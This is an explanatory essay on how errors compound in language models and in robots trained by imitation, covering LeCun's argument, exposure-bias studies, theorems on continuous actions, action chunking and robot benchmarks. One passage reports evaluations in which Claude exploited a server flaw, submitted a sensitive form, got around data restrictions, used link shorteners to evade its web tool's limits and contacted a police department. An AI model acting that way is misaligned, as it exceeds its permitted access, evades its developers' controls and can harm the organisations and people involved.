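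A more serious problem is that no network can exactly represent everyone who writes on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures how far a model's distribution over whole passages is from the writers'. Even if the network could represent a model at a small distance *d*, next-token prediction may produce one at a distance of about *d* × *H*, where *H* is the number of tokens in a passage. With *d* = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, that is 0.1. The data contain enough information to avoid this, but in the worst case every method that adds up a separate loss for each token has the same problem. For one simple class of models, no efficient method can do much better, assuming a standard conjecture from cryptography.

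*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested learners that copied demonstrators in tasks where the learners could not observe the full situation. Their losses grew strongly with the horizon under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. Together with the results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that compounding error comes more from what the learner can't represent or see than from having too few demonstrations. Someone writing for strangers narrows this mismatch between learner and demonstrator, but someone steering a robot by eye and feel may not.

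Writers also make slips that nobody wants a model to copy. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed a demonstrator who takes a random bad action with probability η at each step in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. At η = 0.01, only one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps is free of slips. In the worst case, the number of recordings a learner needs to do as well as the demonstrator would without slips grows in proportion to the number of runs it takes, on average, to get one without slips. If the learner can ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner reaches, the number of rounds grows only as a power of *H*, the number of steps in a run.

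A stronger language model can serve as the demonstrator. The student model writes, and the teacher model gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. Developers call this on-policy distillation, and it is closely related to DAgger. In Sriraman and colleagues' tests on modular addition and school word problems, the method did much better than behaviour cloning when the teacher was noisy, and about as well when the teacher was reliable.

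### Is a long answer bound to fail?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known argument that errors must ruin long answers. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese wiki page, reproduces his posts. If each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.00004. LeCun argued that training can reduce *e* but cannot remove the problem, and that to fix it, models would have to stop writing one token after another. In September 2025 he still called such models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

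The formula is correct if the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) lists these assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

Dropping the last assumption makes the biggest difference. On the forum thread *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, a commenter pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can make a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. We can put this into a model with two states, on track and in error. Suppose the text goes off track with probability 0.01 at each token and gets back on track with probability 0.1. In the long run, the two kinds of change balance. If *s* is the share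 of tokens in error,

0.01 × (1 − *s*) = 0.1 × *s*, so *s* = 0.01 / 0.11 ≈ 9%

A 1,000-token answer has about nine lapses, each lasting about ten tokens. It has a 91% chance of being on track at the end, and so does a 10,000-token answer. The chance that a 1,000-token answer contains no lapses is 0.00004, but this matters only if a single lapse makes the answer useless.

The two-state model is too optimistic because it assumes that every error can eventually be corrected. Suppose instead that half of all errors are fatal and the other half do no lasting harm. The chance of success over 1,000 tokens is then 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.7%. This is about 150 times LeCun's figure, but it still falls exponentially with length. LeCun's formula therefore holds if *e* counts only fatal errors. A 90% chance of success over 1,000 tokens requires no more than about one fatal error per 10,000 tokens.

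Avoiding mistakes in a long text may be less demanding than it sounds, because most tokens carry little risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens really depended on distant context, while the rest became easier to predict as the text went on. If 50 tokens in 1,000 each carry a 1% risk of error and the others carry none, the chance of no errors is 61%.

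However, accuracy can also fall faster when errors aren't independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on repetitive tasks with fixed rules. The models were nearly perfect on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed around a certain length. It fell faster than LeCun's formula would predict because earlier steps made later errors more likely.

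### Do real models recover?

Language models train on people's text, but when they generate, they continue their own. Researchers call this difference exposure bias, and they were arguing about whether it makes mistakes build up well before chatbots. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues proposed reducing it with reinforcement learning, which lets the model practise on its own output. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that the language models of the time often recovered from their mistakes by themselves. Continuing their own text made their output somewhat worse, but the effect was limited and didn't grow as the text got longer.

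By contrast, *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) found that errors did accumulate and led to poor text, and that perplexity failed to capture this. Developers calculate perplexity on text that people wrote, so it doesn't measure what happens when a model continues from its own mistakes. The two studies agree that exposure bias does some harm but disagree about whether the harm grows. Both tested models far weaker than today's.

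More recent work uses long tasks in which every step has a right answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the totals are 12 and then −28. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the best of the smaller models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first.

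Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. When the record was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the proportion of wrong answers rose, and making the models larger did not fix this.

The researchers suggest that this follows from pretraining, because the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. In the terms of the self-delusion argument, the model treats its own mistakes as evidence about the kind of writer it is imitating.

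By contrast, Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted the models away from continuing the text plausibly and towards getting the answer right. Another possible explanation they give is that the models work on each turn afresh, since the record leaves out their earlier reasoning and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the record also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

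Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single turn. Without it, none of the models could reliably add up more than about six numbers. The leading models of 2025 used reasoning to reach these lengths with at least 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate per step that this implies if no mistake is ever corrected.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
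| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

Sinha and colleagues point out that (1 − *e*)ⁿ also makes small improvements in accuracy very valuable. A model with a 1% error rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.1% the number of steps rises to 693, and at 0.01% to about 6,900.

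Errors also compound in written reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that steps were wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 8.9% of the time after an error. Most steps after an error were still correct, but a correct step doesn't repair the result. A model that writes 7 + 5 = 13 and then correctly adds 10 gets 23 instead of 22. *FoE* (2026) describes how a wrong value that stays in the reasoning produces further errors each time the model uses it. Correcting the later errors helps little unless the model also corrects the first one.

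Models also become less likely to change a wrong answer after repeating it. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models answered questions about videos over several turns as new clues arrived. They changed a wrong answer at the next turn 61.5% of the time after giving it once, but only 23.5% of the time after giving it four or more times in a row. Some of this decline occurs because harder questions produce longer runs of wrong answers, but the fixed recovery rate in the two-state model is still probably wrong for conversations like these.

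Models working as agents get more help correcting their mistakes, because they take actions on a computer and see the results. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of web and office tasks. In one run, the agent was looking up a flight and typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, about half, on their own, typically in two or three steps. On the office and desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

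Recovering from only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from some, and 21% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably lead to more errors that are difficult to fix, so recovery may not explain all the difference. But the numbers fit the version of LeCun's formula in which only uncorrected errors count.

### The cost of a failed attempt

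A mistake that ruins an answer may still do little harm. If a model's program doesn't work, the user can delete it and ask for another. The new attempt starts from the same prompt, without the old mistakes in the text to make new ones more likely.

Retrying can turn a mediocre success rate into a very good one. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded 52% of the time on Holson's household tasks. Suppose a language model has the same success rate on programming problems, its attempts are independent, and a set of tests reliably shows whether a program works. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is

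1 − 0.48⁵ = 97.5%

A robot can also try again after a failure, unless it broke the plate, which then costs money to replace. If half of its failures broke the plate, its chance of success within five attempts would be 68%, and more attempts would hardly improve it.

The 97.5% figure holds only if attempts are independent, and a model's attempts at the same problem tend to fail in the same way. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) tested two small models on mathematics and programming. Depending on the model and the test, about 40% to 62% of wrong answers repeated an earlier wrong answer to the same problem. In the extreme case, a model solves the same 52% of problems every time and never solves the rest, so retrying doesn't help.

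It also requires a reliable checker. Suppose the tests pass every correct program but also one in ten of the wrong ones. If the user accepts the first program that passes, it will be correct only 92% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. Programs and formal proofs are easy to check by machine, but an essay on the causes of a war isn't. Models also don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse, according to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026). In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 corrected 27% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model corrected only 17%, perhaps because its errors were harder to find.

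Text also stays the same while a model reasons, whereas a robot's surroundings keep changing. This limits how much robots can use the written reasoning that stopped language models from copying their own mistakes. A robot can plan slowly before it reaches for a full glass, but if the glass starts to slip, a correct decision two seconds later comes too late.

### When text operates something

These advantages depend on someone checking the text before it has any effect. A wrong dose in a draft is harmless until a nurse acts on it. When a model works as an agent, its text may be a command that a computer runs immediately, and deleting the text doesn't undo what the command did.

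Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, a message that would have had no consequences if it had remained an unsent draft.

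Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The model was often working around an obstacle rather than drifting away from what a person would have written, so the cases aren't examples of compounding error. But they show that the harm a mistake does depends on what the text is connected to. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

Developers can give some of text's advantages back to agents. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves copies of both the agent's text and its computer environment. After a mistake, the agent can return to an earlier copy and continue with what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models. It works only in environments the developers control, because restoring a copy can't undo a sent email or a payment.

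LeCun's formula applies to actions like these without the usual objections. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something irreversible and harmful at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps.

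## What difference does it make that words are discrete and movements continuous?

The command an agent types either matches what an expert would have typed or it doesn't. A robot arm is always slightly off, so its movements are harder to classify as simply right or wrong. The size of the error matters, and so does whether it then shrinks or grows.

### Left, right or straight ahead

Log loss lets a language model assign probability to both "left" and "right" as the next word and then pick one. No token lies halfway between them, so the model can't output an average of the two.

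The simplest way to train a robot is regression, in which a network outputs one number for each joint or wheel and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the demonstrator's. Suppose people drive around an obstacle, half of them turning 30 degrees to the left (−30) and half 30 degrees to the right (+30). If the network outputs an angle *m*, its average squared error is

½(*m* − 30)² + ½(*m* + 30)² = *m*² + 900

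This is smallest at *m* = 0, so the robot drives straight into the obstacle, which none of the demonstrators did. Roboticists call this mode averaging, because the network averages distinct ways of doing the task, called modes. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because their average is still zero.

Switching to log loss doesn't solve the problem by itself. Any exact angle has a probability of zero, so the network must output a curve whose area over a range of angles gives the probability of that range. The usual choice is a bell curve, which has only one peak, and the best fit to the two groups of drivers puts that peak at an angle of zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can pass an obstacle on either side. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the same effect in reinforcement learning, where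 an agent with a bell-curve policy barely moved when placed between opposite goals.

Diffusion policies, which became popular in robotics from 2023, can represent several options. During training, a program adds random noise to the demonstrated actions and the network learns to remove it. When the robot acts, the network turns pure noise into a movement over several steps. Some starting noise leads to a left turn and some to a right turn. Flow policies, such as π0, work in much the same way.

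### Do robots need several options?

In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested on 28 benchmarks whether these policies succeed because they can represent several possible actions, as roboticists often claim. They gave regression the same networks as the flow policies, which earlier comparisons had usually not done. Flow then beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, all of which required high precision.

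The flow policies didn't seem to produce different ways of doing a task from the same position either. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go around either side of it. From a symmetrical starting position, every movement the researchers sampled went to the same side. On an assembly task called Tool-Hang, replacing each action with the average of 64 sampled actions lowered success only from 80% to 76%. If the samples had included two very different ways of doing the task, averaging them should have lowered success much more.

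Pan and colleagues suggest that robots receive so much detail about their surroundings that two demonstrations rarely show different actions in nearly the same situation. For example, one driver might approach an obstacle slightly left of centre and turn left, while another approaches slightly right of centre and turns right. A regression network can learn to choose the turn based on the car's position.

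The advantage of flow on precise tasks must therefore have another cause. The researchers trained a policy on actions with added noise, teaching it to predict an action and then correct its prediction. It cannot represent several options, but it did about as well as flow. They think correcting a prediction helps the network produce plausible actions in unfamiliar situations.

Later work also suggests that preserving variety isn't essential. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that ordinary diffusion policies increasingly settle on one or a few of the demonstrated options as training goes on. Its own method preserved all four ways of doing a task called Rotate QR Code, but it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 87% for an ordinary diffusion policy. *MARS Policy* (2026) proposes keeping options open only where there is a real choice.

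A robot needs only one action that works, so mode averaging probably explains less of the difference between text and movement than the obstacle example suggests. It may matter more in large datasets that mix many tasks and demonstrators, but Pan and colleagues leave that question open.

### What happens to a small error

When a language model chooses a token, the program adds exactly that token to the text. The computer stores the token as a whole number, and its circuits read a slightly weak voltage as the same digit, so small physical disturbances don't carry over from one step to the next. A robot commanded to move its gripper 10 mm may move it 9.8 mm because of friction or play in the joints, and its next movement then starts 0.2 mm from the intended position. The robot can measure and correct this error, but only if it has learned how.

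Foster and colleagues proved a guarantee for discrete actions that depends on how often the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. When actions are continuous, they disagree at the first step.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give the example of a learner that sees *n* noiseless points on a smooth curve and has to predict the curve's height elsewhere. The size of its error can shrink to about 1/*n*, but in the worst case its predictions are almost never exactly right, so its error rate ε is still 100% and Ross and Bagnell's bound of ε*H*² gives no useful guarantee.

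A useful guarantee for movement has to consider how large the errors are and what the system does with them. Suppose *x* is a robot's distance from its path, *u* is its command, and at each step

next *x* = 0.9*x* + *u*

The demonstrator uses the command *u* = 0 and lets the deviation *x* die away. The learner has wrongly picked up *u* = 0.2*x*. If every recorded state is within 0.001 of zero, the learner's commands are never off by more than 0.0002 on the recordings, which looks like excellent imitation. But when the learner is in control, a deviation that starts at 0.001 grows by 10% at each step.

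| Steps | Demonstrator in control | Learner in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.00007 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.000005 | 0.12 |
| 75 | 0.0000004 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.00000003 | 14 |

The system is stable if left alone, and the learner makes it unstable by reacting to its own deviations.

A more careful learner would avoid this mistake, because the recordings show a command of zero at several values of *x*, which rules out *u* = 0.2*x*. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a more troubling theorem about problems in which the recordings do not contain the information needed to avoid the mistake.

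### Why careful copying can still fail

In their setting, a learner receives *n* demonstrations of *H* steps each. It doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't practise or ask the demonstrator questions. The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, and both the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy are smooth.

The researchers also assume that the system is very forgiving. If two runs have different starting points and different commands, then

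distance after *t* steps ≤ *C*ρᵗ × (starting distance) + Σ *C*ρᵗ⁻ᵏ × (difference between the commands at step *k*)

where the sum runs over steps 1 to *t*, *C* is at least 1, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The effect of any disturbance therefore fades exponentially. The example above satisfies this with *C* = 1 and ρ = 0.9. The condition must hold both when the system runs by itself and when the demonstrator is in control.

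The main theorem covers "simple" policies, which depend only on the current state, change smoothly with it, and have the same randomness, if any, in every state. An ordinary smooth regression network is one example. The researchers constructed a family of problems in which a simple learner can reduce its total error on the demonstrator's states to about ε, which shrinks as *n* grows. Yet for every method that produces simple policies, at least one problem in the family has

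expected loss in use ≥ constant × min(1.05ᴴ × ε, 1/(*ML*²))

*L* and *M* limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy can be. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ grows to about 130. If more data halves ε, the first term reaches the same size only 14 steps later. For discrete actions, by contrast, the loss grows at most as *H*².

The theorem applies however the learner uses the demonstrations, even if it knows how its performance will be scored. The large errors also happen with a fixed probability, so they aren't confined to a few unusual runs.

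The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each state has two coordinates, and in the relevant runs the first is always zero, so the recordings never show how the demonstrator would correct a deviation in it. Copying the demonstrator's response to the second coordinate also cancels an interaction between the coordinates that had kept the first system stable.

Let *a* be the learner's response to a deviation in the first coordinate. With one choice of the constants in the proof, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + *a* in the first system and by −0.9 + *a* in the second. The deviation shrinks only if *a* is between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second, so no value works for both. The best compromise is −0.25, which makes the deviation grow by 15% a step in either system. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but the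 learner would no longer be imitating the demonstrator.

The initial deviation comes from other runs, where the demonstrator follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The demonstrator makes no such error, so it never needs to correct one. If the system were known, the learner could choose a safe response. A language model avoids this problem because its dynamics are known.

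More complicated policies can sometimes avoid this. Suppose each step multiplies a deviation *x* by either 1.5 or −1.5, and the learner doesn't know which. It can alternate between the commands −1.5*x* and 1.5*x*. One of them cancels the deviation exactly, so the deviation disappears within two steps, though it may triple first. The learner can also choose between the commands at random, which gives it an even chance of cancelling the deviation at each step. Neither strategy counts as a simple policy, because the first depends on the time and the second makes a random choice whose size depends on *x*.

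Simchowitz and colleagues proved a weaker result for a broader class of smooth random policies without memory. In a measure that emphasises the worst runs, the loss either grows exponentially or, with extra data, shrinks more slowly than the error on the recordings.

If a system is stable only while the demonstrator is controlling it, like a pole balanced on a hand, the worst-case error grows exponentially whatever kind of policy the imitator uses. The lower bound becomes a constant times 2ᴴ × ε, up to a fixed limit, even for policies that are random, abrupt or have a memory. The proof requires the state to have enough coordinates, at least 43 for a run of 100 steps.

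Demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out are an exception. If the recorded states vary smoothly in every direction, the recordings include the demonstrator's responses to deviations. Then, if both policies are smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, behaviour cloning's loss is at most roughly proportional to *H* times its error on the recordings, plus a term for states near the edge of the data. This holds even if the system is unstable on its own.

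The researchers also simulated one of their difficult but stable systems. A regression policy drifted away exponentially, and its drift got worse during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. A diffusion policy did better, especially when it carried out its movements in batches. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and they eventually beat every learned policy.

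### Letting the system settle

In action chunking, a robot looks once, predicts a series of movements, and carries out several of them before looking again. The robot can't react during a chunk, but if the system is stable by itself, this helps, because the learner can't keep reacting badly to the results of its own mistakes, and deviations have time to fade.

In the example with *u* = 0.2*x*, suppose the learner expects *x* to shrink by 10% a step, as it does in the demonstrations. Its chunk begins with 0.2*x*, then 0.18*x*, then 0.162*x*, and so on. After ℓ steps the deviation is

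0.9ˡ⁻¹ × (0.9 + 0.2ℓ) × *x*, where the exponent is ℓ − 1

With chunks of one step, a deviation *x* grows to 1.1*x* at each step, as before. With chunks of 20 steps, it rises by about 25% and then falls to 0.66*x* by the end of the chunk. After 100 steps, a deviation of 0.001 has shrunk to 0.00013, whereas with one-step chunks it would have grown to 14. Chunks of ten steps would be too short, since the deviation would be 1.12*x* at the end of each.

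Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. The error in use is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the run, if the system is stable by itself, the learner's policy is stable in the dynamics it expects, and the chunks of actions are long enough. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system.

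In simulated tests on the Tool-Hang task, success rose sharply when the robot carried out slightly longer chunks, which are series of movements predicted together. Predicting a long series but carrying out only the first movement did not have the same effect. Chunking suits robot arms because they usually have a fast built-in controller that moves the hand to a commanded position and holds it there. Chunking severely hurt performance in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without this kind of stability. Longer chunks also make a robot slower to respond to changes, such as a glass starting to slip.

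For systems that are unstable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations. While the demonstrator acts, a program adds random pushes to the commands but records the ones the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how the demonstrator recovers. In the example, if pushes carried *x* to 0.5, the learner's command there would be off by 0.1 instead of 0.0002, and training would correct the error.

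The random pushes move the system furthest in the directions where it amplifies errors most, and those are where the learner most needs examples. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under smoothness conditions and with half of the runs left undisturbed, the learner's error in use grows at most in proportion to the length of the run.

In tests on HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, randomly pushing the robot during demonstrations while recording the intended commands worked about as well as methods such as DAgger, which repeatedly ask the demonstrator for corrections. Fairly large pushes helped, but recording the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones ruined performance. The researchers caution that random pushes may not suit very delicate work. It would be hard, for example, to demonstrate threading a needle while a program jogged the robot's hand.

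Diffusion policies can help even if the demonstrator has only one way of doing the task. Their randomness can vary with the state, so the main theorem doesn't apply to them, and the simulation suggests a benefit. Pan and colleagues' results on robot benchmarks are compatible with this. On Tool-Hang, flow still beat regression 72% to 64% when the demonstrator always acted the same way in the same situation. Max Simchowitz co-wrote all three studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

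### Can a robot use tokens too?

Developers can also divide each range of movement into bins and treat every bin as a token. If a joint turns through 180 degrees and has 256 bins, each bin is about 0.7 degrees wide. The network gives each bin a probability and is trained with log loss, as a language model is. This solves the averaging problem, because "30 degrees left" and "30 degrees right" are separate tokens and the network can output either. It can also match the recorded token exactly.

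However, the token only approximates the movement. If the demonstrator turned a joint by 10.3 degrees, the robot may turn it by 10.2, but the recorded next state resulted from the 10.3-degree turn. Simchowitz and colleagues warned that such rounding errors could themselves grow exponentially.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out conditions under which they don't. If disturbances fade quickly, and the probabilities of the learner's tokens change gradually with the state, then for a demonstrator who acts partly at random

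expected loss ≲ *H* √(ln(|Π|/δ) / *n*) + *H*² × ε_q

Here ε_q is the rounding error, and |Π| and δ mean the same as in the earlier bounds. The first term shrinks as the number of demonstrations *n* grows, but the second does not, so even with infinitely many demonstrations the robot would still lose something to rounding, and up to four times as much in a run twice as long. Cao and Xie also proved that no method in a broad class can avoid a loss of about *H* × ε_q in the worst case.

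Rounding can help in a stable system. In the example where next *x* = 0.9*x* + *u*, suppose the available commands are multiples of 0.01. The learner's faulty command of 0.0002 then rounds to zero, and the deviation dies away. But in a system where next *x* = 1.1*x* + *u*, the demonstrator has to keep *x* stable with *u* = −0.2*x*. A learner that copies this rule perfectly but rounds its commands does nothing until *x* reaches 0.025, then overcorrects, and *x* starts growing again. *x* never settles at zero, however many demonstrations the learner has seen.

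The choice of tokens matters too. Some developers train a network to find a compact set of movements that represents the demonstrations well, instead of using equal bins. Cao and Xie constructed cases in which these learned tokens have a tiny average error on the demonstrations but cause a large loss when the robot acts, even with unlimited data and a stable system. This happens because a small change in the state can switch the robot to a very different movement. Equal bins avoid this because neighbouring movements always receive the same token or a nearby one. Cao and Xie note that one successful recent method, which converts movements into frequencies and then bins them, outperformed learned tokens.

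Tokens therefore remove the averaging, but movement tokens still differ from words. A word is the same word when the model reads it back, while a movement token stands for a range of movements with slightly different results. Whether those differences matter depends on the system's stability.

### The walker that didn't fall behind

These theorems describe worst cases, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walking figure showed no such problem, even in their longest runs. The figure sends continuous commands to six joints, and its imitators used neither chunks nor tokens. If an error had grown by even 5% a step, it would have become about 39 billion times larger over 500 steps, and the imitators would have fallen over long before the end.

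The experiment is consistent with the theorems, which show only that some systems behave badly. The walker may have been easier to copy because walking repeats the same cycle, so a longer run adds examples without adding many new situations. Its steps may also have varied enough to show how the demonstrator corrects small deviations, as the exception for spread-out data requires. Foster and colleagues did not test either explanation. On HalfCheetah and the humanoid, which are similar simulated bodies, adding pushes to the demonstrations improved results considerably, so their original recordings apparently lacked useful corrections.

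The walker experiment does support one of the warnings about squared error. When the researchers trained policies with log loss, using a bell curve for each command, the loss on held-out recordings was a good guide to how well the figure walked. Training with squared error produced about equally good walkers, but the held-out error was a worse guide, because some policies with nearly the same error received quite different rewards.

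## How far has copying people taken robots that handle objects and walk?

In those simulated tests, another neural network supplied the demonstrations. Real robots mostly have to learn from people. Copying has taken them much further in handling objects, which roboticists call manipulation, than in walking. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how companies adapt its models to jobs as different as handling food and driving a wheel loader. Each company trains a model on its own demonstrations, watches where the robot goes wrong, and records more demonstrations to cover those cases. This resembles DAgger, except that engineers choose the new demonstrations by hand. Walking robots learn mainly by trial and error in simulation, guided by recordings of people.

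### Household tasks chosen by an outsider

Benjie Holson's household challenges are a fairer test than most company demonstrations because the robots' builders didn't pick the tasks. Holson set a bronze, a silver and a gold task in each of five categories. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.6 model further on demonstrations of each task, using less than nine hours of data for most. The robots managed the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two. One robot went through a self-closing door while holding it open. Another made a peanut butter sandwich, which the company thinks is harder than using a key, although Holson ranked the sandwich task lower.

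The average success rate of 52% leaves out partial progress. On average, the robots got 72% of the way through a task. If both averages cover the same attempts, the robots got about 40% of the way on average when they failed.

For comparison, the company used the same demonstrations to train an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but had never controlled a robot. It completed none of the tasks and made 9% progress on average. π0.6 also started out as a vision-language model, so most of the difference must come from its earlier training on robot data. A few hours of demonstrations were enough only because π0.6 had already learned to grasp, lift and wipe from a very large collection of other recordings.

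### From 64% to 99%

Generalist reports much higher success rates for GEN-1, announced in April 2026, on tasks the company chose. Each task took about an hour of robot data. The company compared GEN-1 with its predecessor, GEN-0, and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
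| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

In another test, the robot packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without human help. A robot that failed once in 100 attempts and couldn't recover would almost never manage that. To have an even chance of doing so, it could fail only about once in 2,600 attempts.

Copying alone did not produce these results. Generalist says GEN-1 includes reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model, as well as better pretraining on more data. The company doesn't separate their effects, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 64% to 99% came from imitation. The rise from 19% to 64% is clearer evidence for imitation, because those figures are for GEN-0 without and with pretraining.

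Reinforcement learning also contributed to GEN-1's speed. The robot folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. Generalist says it can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which imitation alone doesn't train a policy to do.

### Learning a task from one example

Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, may be the best evidence for imitation in manipulation, even though its model has lower success rates. The paper describes a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without retraining. The demonstration goes into the model's 30-second memory, much like a worked example in a chatbot's prompt.

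Over ten tasks, such as opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet, this succeeded 59% of the time on average. Ten small training updates on five minutes of data, or about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. A single update on one minute of data raised it to 66.5%. The ten updates changed the network's weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that they slightly rearrange what the model already knows. Some researchers think reinforcement learning does something similar to language models, drawing out abilities they already gained in pretraining.

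The model also went beyond its examples. After training on demonstrations of someone sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, it could use a banana instead. Given a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl. A search of nearly 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data found nothing closely resembling this.

GEN-1.5's ability to learn from a demonstration in its memory appeared during pretraining, as the model got better at predicting people's next actions. Generalist did not train it specifically for this. Language models acquired the same ability in much the same way, so pretraining on actions seems to produce some of the same benefits as pretraining on text. But Generalist describes the tasks as simple and short, and says skills learned from one example are more brittle than those learned through further training.

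### What the tasks leave out

None of these tests comes close to a day of housework. Most of the tasks take seconds or minutes, and the companies collected data on each task beforehand for GEN-1 and Holson's challenges. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Patel that folding a T-shirt was only a way to check the basics. He wants to tell a robot when he likes dinner and which day to do the laundry, then leave it to run the house for six months or a year.

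Over that length of time, small failure rates matter. A robot that did 50 jobs a day would fail about 24 times a day at a 52% success rate, and once every two days at 99%. One failure every two days might be acceptable if the robot drops a sock, but not if it leaves the stove on. The published success rates count these failures equally. They also don't measure whether the robot detects its failures or leaves things alone when it should.

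Levine thinks mistakes are less of an obstacle here than in driving. He points out that parents might let a child wash dishes without constant supervision, even though dishes break, but nobody would let a child learn to drive that way. He also argues that physical mistakes can be easier to learn from than mistakes in text. A badly folded shirt is plain to see, while someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out. So although errors in text are easy to undo, somebody has to notice them first.

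### Practising on real robots

Behaviour cloning treats everything in a demonstration as correct, including pauses and clumsy movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) state in *π∗0.6* that a policy that learns only by imitation can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

Their model, π∗0.6, first learns from demonstrations and then practises. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. A second network studies all the attempts and learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. The researchers then calculate whether a stretch of movement did better or worse than expected:

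advantage = steps expected before − steps taken − steps expected after

Suppose the network predicts that making an espresso will take another 400 steps. If the robot works for 50 steps and the estimate falls to 300, the advantage is 400 − 50 − 300 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of schedule. If it instead fumbles the cup during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is −70.

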